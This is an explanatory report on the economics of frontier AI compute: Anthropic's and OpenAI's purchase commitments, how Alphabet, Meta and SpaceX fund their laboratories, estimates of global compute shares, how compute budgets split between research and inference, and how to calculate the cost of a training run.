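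The official total excludes the $150 to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

Of the official total of $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion came from agreements that one side could end or that still depended on something else, such as a supplier getting financing or a permit. The remaining 76% had no such conditions, slightly more than the 70% that Tully found to be non-cancellable in his smaller set of contracts. The conditional agreements made up a smaller share of the payments then due within a year, at $4.3 billion of $69.8 billion.

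Half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, then $380.9 billion over the next three and a quarter years, an average of $117 billion a year. It spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $39 billion a year, so its yearly bill will roughly triple even if it signs no more contracts.

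### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders rely on its announcements and on press reports. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX to invest $500 billion in US data centers over four years. OpenAI later used the name for most of its data-center projects.

OpenAI's largest known computing contract is with Oracle. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing over about five years, starting in 2027. That averages about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

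Crusoe builds the data center at Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas. Oracle rents it, buys the chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. Oracle must pay for the chips long before OpenAI has paid for using them. In February 2026, Oracle announced that it would raise $45 to $50 billion that year by borrowing and selling shares, to build capacity for OpenAI and other customers. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe its lenders and landlords.

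OpenAI has also promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and about $138 billion from Amazon. It has announced deals for six gigawatts of AMD chips, five gigawatts of Nvidia chips and ten gigawatts of chips it is designing with Broadcom. Many of these chips will probably go into data centers that OpenAI already pays for through a cloud contract, so the chip deals cannot simply be added to the cloud commitments.

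In late 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had commitments of $1.4 trillion over eight years for about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. The forecast later rose to $665 billion and reached about $750 billion by September, according to a post by Parekh (2026).

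The $1.4 trillion and $600 billion figures measure different things, so the lower one does not by itself show that OpenAI has scaled back its plans. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would cost $1.5 trillion to build, close to Altman's $1.4 trillion. Suppliers and their lenders would pay much of that upfront, and OpenAI would repay them over many years, some of them after 2030. In April 2026, OpenAI was still telling investors that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030.

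OpenAI's $750 billion is also hard to compare with Anthropic's $900.9 billion, because OpenAI's figure is a forecast that ends in 2030 and Anthropic's is a total of contracts that run to 2045. The closest match is the $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to owe by the end of 2030 under contracts it has already signed, though it may well sign more before then.

### Fixed payments and customers who can leave

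Anthropic's customers are much less bound by contract than Anthropic is. About $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to Kahn. Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Two customers supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in that period.

In June, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which would cover 15% of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay in the year starting in October. The rest must come from new sales, most of them without long contracts, or from investors.

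If the prices Anthropic charges for its models fell, its revenue would drop even if customers used them as much as before, while the minimum payments it owes for computing would stay the same. To reduce this risk, it offers lower prices to customers who sign for several years and promise a minimum payment. This makes its income more certain but reduces what it earns from each unit of computing it sells.

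Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to reserve computing capacity years before it knows what that capacity will earn. It would lose customers to competitors if it reserved too little, and could be unable to pay if it reserved too much. He said Anthropic therefore bases its orders on a low forecast of its growth, near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten.

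This rule protects Anthropic only if its forecasts are good, and its growth has been too fast and too recent to test them well. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. If the company still followed the rule, its low forecast must have risen steeply in half a year. A forecast based on a few exceptional months could prove too high.

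### When builders deliver late

Anthropic can also lose money if capacity arrives too late. Parekh counts at least 47 large US data-center projects that ran into delays, withdrawals or official obstacles in 2026. Some of Anthropic's suppliers have renegotiated leases and delivery dates. Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that several of the companies that will run its data centers have little experience.

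Many suppliers need outside money to buy chips and finish buildings. If borrowing becomes more expensive, they may deliver late, deliver less or fail to deliver. A loss of confidence in AI could therefore reduce Anthropic's computing supply even if it kept its customers.

The contracts give Anthropic some protection. It can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers, and it can leave a $45 billion contract with Nscale under conditions tied to a large project in West Virginia. Builders also bear some of the cost. The data-center company Cipher, for example, agreed to pay the first $359 million of any overruns at a Texas site for Fluidstack.

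Cancelling a contract because of late delivery would still leave Anthropic short of computing. It would have to turn customers away, postpone research or rent from someone else at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, about half of its total spending on computing and infrastructure.

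## Laboratories funded by a parent company

Alphabet funds Google DeepMind, and Meta funds Meta Superintelligence Labs, so neither laboratory raises money from outside investors. The parent companies buy or rent the computing and decide how much each laboratory may use. Each laboratory competes for chips with its parent's other businesses.

### From advertising profit to data centers

For years, Alphabet could pay for DeepMind's computing from its own income. In 2025 Alphabet's operations generated $164.7 billion of cash, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital expenditure (capex), which covers buildings, chips and other equipment that lasts for years. The remaining $73.3 billion was its free cash flow.

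By the middle of 2026, Alphabet was spending more cash than it took in. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that its third-quarter capital expenditure was 121% of the cash from its operations. Meta's free cash flow also turned negative that quarter, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Alphabet | Meta |
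|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Operating income | $40.6 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Capex | $51.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Capex a year earlier | $24.0 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Planned capex for all of 2026 | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion |

Both companies still made large profits. A company pays for a chip up front but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, as depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation for the quarter was $8.4 billion, so most of the $51.4 billion will reduce its profits later. Meta's operating income would have been $22.9 billion without a legal settlement.

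In June Alphabet arranged to sell about $90 billion of shares, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). Of this, $40 billion is to come from a program for selling shares gradually at the market price, so only about $50 billion arrived in June. Alphabet expects to use roughly $30 billion from the program for taxes on employees' share awards, according to Pulse 2.0's *Alphabet Raises $80 Billion To Expand AI Infrastructure And Compute Capacity* (2026). That leaves about $60 billion of the total for data centers and other purposes. Alphabet also borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter.

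In October, Meta announced a plan to raise $95 billion for AI. About $60 billion would come from a new class of non-voting shares, according to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would keep his majority of the votes. Meta also offered $22.5 billion of ordinary shares through forward sales, in which a company agrees on terms now but can deliver the shares and collect the money later.

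### How Google divides its computing

Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, described how the company plans its computing at a conference in March 2026 (Alphabet, 2026). Her team adds up the computing that Google's own businesses and its cloud customers want, works out the cost, and estimates what each use will earn. It expects fairly certain returns soon from some uses and accepts a long wait for returns from others. It checks the results often and moves capacity when demand changes.

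The financial return on DeepMind's work is hard to measure. Ashkenazi called Gemini, its main family of models, a foundation for the whole company. Better models can increase revenue from search, advertising and the cloud, but nobody can say exactly how much of that revenue a particular training run produced. The return on renting the same chips to a cloud customer is much easier to calculate.

Ashkenazi expected Google's cloud business to get about half, or slightly more, of the company's machine-learning compute in 2026. Some of that compute still runs DeepMind's models, because the cloud business sells Gemini to companies. DeepMind shares the rest with search, YouTube and advertising, which use AI to rank results and recommend videos.

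Google has not had enough computing for all of these uses. Ashkenazi said demand for its cloud had exceeded supply for several quarters in a row, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected the shortage to last through 2026. In July Alphabet warned that it was adding more expensive capacity from other cloud companies, according to S&P Global (2026). DeepMind can therefore be short of chips even though its parent owns more AI computing than any other company.

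Meta has a similar conflict, because its chips also run the large models that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which bring in most of its revenue. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, Meta divided its AI computing about equally between these models and frontier AI. Zuckerberg then promised the new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", and Meta signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

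### Why capex is not the laboratory's budget

The parent companies' public capex figures are a poor guide to their AI laboratories' budgets, partly because capex covers so much else. Alphabet's capex pays for computing for DeepMind, Google's consumer products, cloud customers and ventures such as the self-driving car company Waymo. About 60% of its planned capex for 2026 is for servers, and the rest is for data centers and networking equipment.

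Computing also lags behind spending, so when capex doubles in a year, the laboratory's computing does not double right away. A building started in 2026 may open a year or more later and then house several generations of chips. Pichai told investors that the capacity available in 2026 depended on what Alphabet had spent in earlier years.

Capex also leaves out some of the computing a laboratory uses. Meta (2026) counts rented cloud computing as an ordinary expense, so its contracts with cloud companies add to its laboratory's capacity without adding to capex. Capex excludes electricity and researchers' salaries too. But the capex figure that Meta (2026) gives investors does include repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases made with a loan.

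By Epoch AI's middle estimates, OpenAI had slightly more computing power than DeepMind at the end of 2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, while Alphabet's capital expenditure was almost six times as much. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different kinds of spending, but the gap shows that Alphabet's total would greatly overstate DeepMind's budget.

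### xAI's merger with SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as an independent company, and at first it raised money much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. It sold $6 billion of shares in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. In July 2025 it raised $10 billion, half of it by borrowing, and in January 2026 it sold $20 billion of shares. Bloomberg reported plans for a separate company that would raise about $20 billion, up to $12.5 billion of it in debt, to buy Nvidia GPUs and lease them to xAI.

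In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. The merger gave the laboratory, now called SpaceXAI, a parent with income from rocket launches and satellite internet, though it brought in no new money by itself.

That income was far smaller than Google's or Meta's advertising income, and SpaceX still needed outside money. It raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June. In October it secured $40 billion of debt to lease GPUs, according to Primack. He also notes that the main stock indices already include SpaceX. Pension and index funds that follow those indices buy its shares automatically, so many people now help finance the laboratory without having chosen to.

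SpaceX also rents computing to its laboratory's competitors. In May 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, more than half of the roughly 550,000 H100 equivalents that the two sites had together at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

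SpaceXAI cannot use the chips that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, but its total computing may not have fallen, because SpaceX planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic originally agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, three quarters of what xAI raised in its largest round, and later additions to the deal more than double that rent. SpaceX therefore has a strong reason to keep renting out chips unless its own laboratory can earn more with them.

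### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five leading laboratories together probably used less than half. Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

Epoch estimated the world total from chip sales. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, but some were not yet running. The chips in operation had the power of about 16 million H100s if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

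The quality of the evidence varies by laboratory. OpenAI disclosed the electric power of its data centers, which Epoch converted into H100-equivalents using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. Epoch then checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending and likely rental prices. For Anthropic, Epoch relied partly on an internal memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. SpaceXAI's capacity is easier to estimate because most of its chips were at two well-studied sites.

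Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, but their laboratories' shares are harder to estimate because neither company publishes them. The table combines the ranges that Epoch AI published in September with the two possible world totals. The percentages use Epoch's middle estimate for each laboratory.

| Laboratory | 90% range, millions of H100-equivalents | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
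|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | | 38% | 51% |

The claim that the five used less than half therefore depends on how quickly companies install their chips. With a six-month delay, the middle estimates add up to slightly more than half. The total also depends on what counts as a laboratory's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch thinks including the chips used for this might add about 25% to OpenAI's figure.

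Much of the remaining compute probably goes to smaller developers, models that anyone can download, and uses such as recommendation systems, image generation and biology. But the laboratories' share was rising. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled.

### How the two kinds of funding compare

A parent company can usually raise money more cheaply than an independent laboratory. Alphabet was worth almost $4 trillion in March 2026, and at that price its $90 billion share sale would be just over 2% of the company, whereas OpenAI sold 14% of itself for $122 billion. Alphabet can also borrow on its own credit, while lenders to Anthropic relied on Broadcom or Google to support most of the debt behind Anthropic's chips and data centers. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has given $98.5 billion in guarantees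 and similar promises for other companies' data centers and power equipment.

DeepMind also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin. Google Cloud kept 36.2% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, so $1 of its services cost about 64 cents to provide. Alphabet as a whole saves less than this suggests, because when cloud customers would rent every available chip, it gives up the full rent on each one it assigns to DeepMind.

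A parent company can increase AI spending quickly because it doesn't have to negotiate a funding round first. Alphabet raised its 2026 capex plan from $175–185 billion in February to $195–205 billion in July, and Meta said it would move money to AI from its loss-making virtual reality business. But Ashkenazi pointed out that a company can add only so much capacity within the same year, because data centers take time to build. In 2025, OpenAI tripled its data center power capacity by renting, while the largest cloud companies' capex grew by about 70%.

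Investors' opinions affect both kinds of laboratory, but a parent company is better protected from them. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after its third-quarter results, wiping out over $280 billion of market value (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Investors were worried about slower growth in search as well as the cost of AI. The fall took no cash from Alphabet, which kept its spending plan, but at a price 11% lower the company must sell about 12% more new shares to raise the same sum. In early December, by contrast, OpenAI was still short of the target for its private funding round.

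The parent companies also have much more revenue to cover their commitments. Alphabet has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that have not started, according to Rijo. Some of these commitments are unrelated to AI, such as those for video rights. The total equals about two years of Alphabet's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments equal about 13 years of its revenue, so Alphabet is much less likely to have committed to more than it can pay.

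An independent laboratory can choose its chips more freely, within the limits of its contracts. Anthropic uses four makes of chip, and OpenAI has made deals for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Broadcom. Google mainly uses its own TPUs internally and trained Gemini on them. It can design TPUs for DeepMind's needs and move them easily between its businesses, but DeepMind depends heavily on this one family of chips, which Google also sells to DeepMind's competitors.

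## How a developer's yearly compute budget is divided

Final training runs usually use a smaller share of a developer's compute than inference or other research. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute and just under $2 billion on inference in 2024. The figures come from press reports on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter of the year. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute "amortized over multiple years".

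That last item means the $1 billion was one year's charge for a larger expense. Epoch assumed that OpenAI was spreading the expense over two years, which makes the full amount $2 billion. If the period was three years, research compute was $3 billion and the R&D total was $6 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch combined the two.

To estimate the cost of final runs, Epoch looked at models that OpenAI released or announced between the spring of 2024 and the end of March 2025, since models usually come out some months after training. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch had better evidence about the chips used to train it, including satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, than about its training FLOP. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

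Using the geometric mean of each range gives about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of $390 million, so GPT-4.5 alone probably accounts for most of the $500 million. The estimated cost is $130 million with every input at its lowest and $1.2 billion with every input at its highest. Even the highest estimate is less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute.

For the other models, Epoch estimated FLOP first and converted them into dollars. Some of the estimates have very wide ranges. For example, the upper estimate for the video model Sora Turbo is a hundred times the lower one.

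OpenAI's other finances are consistent with the total. It had about $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024 and made a large loss, so it must have spent much more than $4 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would also leave a plausible margin of about 50%. But these figures don't show how OpenAI divided its R&D compute, and that part of the estimate depends mostly on GPT-4.5.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took total R&D compute from the listing documents rather than from leaks. They estimated the cost of the final training runs from what is known about the released models. The dollar amounts in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

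| Company | R&D compute over twelve months | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one family of video models, Hailuo. Denain and Wu estimate that the final run of Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is probably too low, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the Hailuo experiments from the R&D total.

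The totals also have problems. Z.ai's total covers only computing services bought from other companies and leaves out research on its own hardware, so the true share of final runs may be lower. For MiniMax, Epoch AI elsewhere gives R&D compute of $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. That is slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for a full year that includes those months, so the two calculations must count something differently.

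Companies behind the frontier may spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs, because they can copy methods that the leaders paid to discover and train on the leaders' output. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's share is consistent with this hypothesis, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to test the hypothesis properly.

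All these percentages are shares of money, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. A developer prepares a final run carefully and keeps the chips busy, while experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If utilisation was 30% in OpenAI's final runs and 15% in its other R&D work, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs bought about 18% of the FLOP.

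### Why experiments cost so much

A single experiment can be cheap. A trial model with a tenth of the final model's active parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, needs only a hundredth of the computation. But OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on final runs. At equal utilisation, that would pay for about 900 such trials per final run.

Developers can easily use many trial runs, because they have several options for the model's design, the mixture of training data and the training settings. Some improvements also disappear in larger models, so Reflection AI tested every change to Beam on a series of increasingly large models. The larger trials quickly become expensive, since ten trials that each use a tenth of the final run's computation cost as much as the final run.

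A developer that doesn't test its choices before the final run risks making a serious mistake in it. In a run like GPT-4.5's, such a mistake could waste hundreds of millions of dollars and occupy tens of thousands of chips for months.

Some of the money produces no useful result. When software errors or broken chips interrupt a run, the developer has to repeat part of the work. The developer also pays for rented chips while they sit idle between jobs.

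Generating synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, takes more computing than writing only the finished data would. The developer may have a model produce many answers to each question, use another model to check them, and throw most of them away.

Reinforcement learning has increased the computing needed for both experiments and final runs. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, released from September 2024, Epoch assumed that the extra training took 1 to 30% of the computation used to train the underlying model. Two years later, Beam's main reinforcement learning campaign took about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as its pretraining. That campaign was part of Beam's final run, but a developer also has to test new tasks and scoring rules beforehand. Very small trial models are probably less useful for these tests than for pretraining experiments, because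 they rarely complete hard tasks and so give the developer little to learn from.

Developers also train models they never release. A model may turn out no better than its predecessor or too expensive to run for customers, or the developer may want it only to generate training data for smaller models.

Nobody has published how much each of these activities costs. Denain and Wu used subtraction to calculate the spending on everything except final training runs, so their figures cannot show whether small trials, synthetic data or unreleased models took most of it.

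### Where an experiment ends and a final run begins

Denain and Wu define a final run as all the training that went into a released model, both pretraining and later stages. They count a pretrained base only once if several released models share it.

Under this definition, a run can change category after it has finished, even though the computing it used stays the same. If a developer trains a large model for three months and then decides not to release it, the whole cost counts as research. If the developer instead releases a trial model that did unexpectedly well, the trial becomes a final run.

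Synthetic data raises a similar difficulty. Denain and Wu count the compute used to generate it before training separately from the final run. The model also generates large amounts of text during reinforcement learning, but this counts toward the final run because it happens during training. A developer that moved data generation from before training to reinforcement learning would report a higher share for final runs without changing its total spending.

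Definitions of training compute can differ widely. OpenAI's $3 billion of "training" compute for 2024 is about six times Epoch's estimate for final training runs, so it must include much more than training released models.

The 10% figure for final training runs is a rough guide and could change considerably from year to year. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. In a year without a run of that size, final runs would have taken a much smaller share of its R&D compute.

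### The growing share of inference

Company accounts show the division between R&D and inference more clearly. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic and the two Chinese companies, with OpenAI's 2024 spending for comparison.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
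| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute, about 70% of its $9.7 billion in total expenses. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compared three companies and found that each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined.

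Epoch calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative". They rely on reports by The Information that Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training and to have a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion in revenue. A gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Epoch took the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, to be the cost of inference.

OpenAI's spending on cloud computing rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch divides the 2025 total roughly evenly between R&D and inference, or about $8 billion each. On that split, spending on inference would have grown more than fourfold in a year, and spending on R&D compute by about 60%.

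OpenAI's leaked accounts suggest a larger share for R&D. Research made up 64% of what Microsoft charged OpenAI for research and cost of revenue in 2025, or more if the cost of revenue includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales, which isn't a charge for compute. But OpenAI also had other suppliers, and a larger part of their compute may have gone to inference. The R&D share was probably between half and two thirds.

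Epoch AI gives a total of about $50 billion for OpenAI in 2026 but doesn't break it down. If half went to R&D, that would be $25 billion, five times as much as in 2024. If final training runs still took a tenth of the R&D share, they would cost about $2.5 billion in total.

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are not quite comparable. Cloud companies also sell both developers' models on their own platforms, and Anthropic pays for the computing behind these sales and includes it in its costs. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing Microsoft used to sell its models, so its inference costs look lower than they would under Anthropic's method.

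### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals about 2026

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Sacra warns that this sum covers more than serving customers, so it cannot be used to calculate gross margin. Outsiders also cannot calculate the cost of inference from usage because, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), Anthropic does not report how many tokens it processes for customers or what each one costs.

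Total compute spending still gives some clues about how it is divided. Parekh calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Unless it was selling its models far below cost, most of that money went to research. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure had fallen to 48 cents, and serving customers could account for a large part of that.

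Anthropic must also have cut the cost of inference relative to its prices. At 2025's estimated rate of 60 cents per dollar of revenue, inference for the first nine months of 2026 would have cost $19.9 billion, more than the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on all compute and infrastructure. If the rate was 40 cents, inference cost about $13.3 billion and left $5.5 billion for research and other infrastructure. At 30 cents, it cost $10 billion and left $8.8 billion. Without knowing the rate, investors cannot tell whether Anthropic spends more on serving current customers or developing future models.

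### Research and customers compete for the same chips

Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Its total capacity in a given month is therefore nearly fixed. If customers want more than Anthropic planned for, it can take chips from research, limit what customers use, or rent more at short notice for a higher price.

In the short term, a developer earns more by using compute to serve customers than by using it for research. At a gross margin of 40%, $100 million of compute spent serving customers brings in about $167 million of revenue, if there is enough demand. The same amount spent on research brings in nothing that quarter, but next year's models depend on it. A developer that cuts research for too long risks losing its customers to a competitor with a better model.

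A stock-market listing may add to the pressure to use compute for customers rather than research. Forlini reports that Anthropic says in its prospectus that it is focused on improving its ratio of revenue to compute spending. That ratio fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third. Moving a chip from research to serving a paying customer would raise the ratio immediately, while any benefit from research would appear much later.

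Anthropic manages its chips as one pool, but it may be unable to switch some of them to research. Epoch AI notes that developers may not control the chips that run their models on cloud companies' platforms. Those chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The share has probably risen, since cloud marketplaces brought in an estimated 20 to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025 and about 44% of its total revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

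Research can also use chips that customers leave idle, for example at night. Generating synthetic data suits these idle periods because the developer can divide it into small jobs and stop at any time. A large pretraining run needs the same block of connected chips for weeks or months, so it can't be done this way.

A training run that lasts several months can take up a much larger share of a developer's chips during that time than of its yearly compute budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. If the growth was steady, it had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when it was probably training GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of them. The run cost roughly 6% of OpenAI's compute spending for 2024, but it occupied between a fifth and half of the company's chips for several months.

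## What a single training run costs

The cost of a training run depends on how many chip-hours it takes and what each one costs. Two formulas connect the cost with the size of the run:

- Computation in FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation × duration
- Rental cost = number of chips × duration in hours × price per chip-hour

Both formulas multiply the number of chips by the duration to get chip-hours, so a developer can work out how much computation a budget buys before deciding how many chips to use or for how long.

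### What $1 billion buys

Suppose a developer has $1 billion for one run and rents Nvidia H100s at $2 an hour.

1. The money buys 500 million chip-hours, or 1.8 trillion chip-seconds.
2. An H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40% utilisation it performs about 396 trillion.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, 70 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

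To finish in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, the developer needs about 208,000 chips. With half as many, the run would take 200 days for the same rent. In February 2025 the largest AI data center, Colossus 1, had about 200,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, slightly too few for the 100-day run. The largest in late 2026, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the run would need about a seventh of them.

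A utilisation of 40% is optimistic. At 20%, about what OpenAI achieved with GPT-3, the same $1 billion buys only half as much computation.

The price of $2 is reasonable for 2026, but rental prices have moved a lot. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chips for rent without a contract had sold out. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rental prices rose over 2026 as a whole, while the prices AI companies charge customers fell. Late in the year, however, sellers had unsold servers and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

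Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work. Nvidia's B200, from its Blackwell generation, can perform up to about 2,250 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 2.3 times as many as the H100. At equal utilisation, it is the better choice if it costs less than 2.3 times as much, or about $4.55 an hour when an H100 costs $2. The last row of the table assumes a price of $4 an hour.

| Chip, price per hour and utilisation | Chip-hours for $1 billion | FLOP | Chips needed for 100 days |
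|---|---|---|---|
| H100, $2.00, 40% | 500 million | 7.1 × 10^26 | 208,000 |
| H100, $1.70, 40% | 588 million | 8.4 × 10^26 | 245,000 |
| H100, $2.35, 40% | 426 million | 6.1 × 10^26 | 177,000 |
| H100, $2.00, 20% | 500 million | 3.6 × 10^26 | 208,000 |
| B200, $4.00, 40% | 250 million | 8.1 × 10^26 | 104,000 |

Companies that buy chips have gained more from Blackwell than the last row suggests. Epoch AI found that the computing power a dollar buys in new AI chips was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. If rental prices fell to match, $1 billion would buy about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, but chip owners have little reason to pass the whole gain on to renters while chips are scarce.

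### Three ways to calculate the cost

A developer that owns its chips pays no hourly price, so outsiders must decide how much of the hardware's cost to assign to one run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues compared three methods for doing this in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). They started with 276 notable models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and kept the 41 that were among the ten largest by training compute at release.

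Their preferred method gives the amortised cost of hardware plus the cost of energy. They estimated the purchase price of each chip, including its share of the server and the network, and charged the run for the value the chip lost while the run lasted. Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, so Cottier and colleagues tied the loss to the rate at which GPUs improve. On their assumption, a chip is worth about 72% of its purchase price after one year. The charge is:

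Amortised hardware cost = value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year × 0.32

If a chip and its share of the equipment are worth $50,000 when the run starts, each hour of training on that chip costs about $1.84, plus electricity. This figure depends on how fast the chip and equipment are assumed to lose value. The rental price of an H100 rose by almost 40% in five months when the chip was already about three years old, so these chips have probably held their value better than the formula predicts. If so, the formula overestimates the cost of recent runs.

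The cloud rental method multiplies chip-hours by the price that cloud companies charged for the same type of chip at the time. It needs less information, but its results were about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues expected this, because frontier developers usually own their hardware or negotiate private prices.

The full development method adds experiments, failed attempts and the pay of research staff. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3. They assumed developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times as much computation as its final run. To estimate staff costs, they counted the contributors named in each model's technical report and estimated how much of their time each person spent on the model. A full-time researcher cost about $330,000 a year, including shares in the company.

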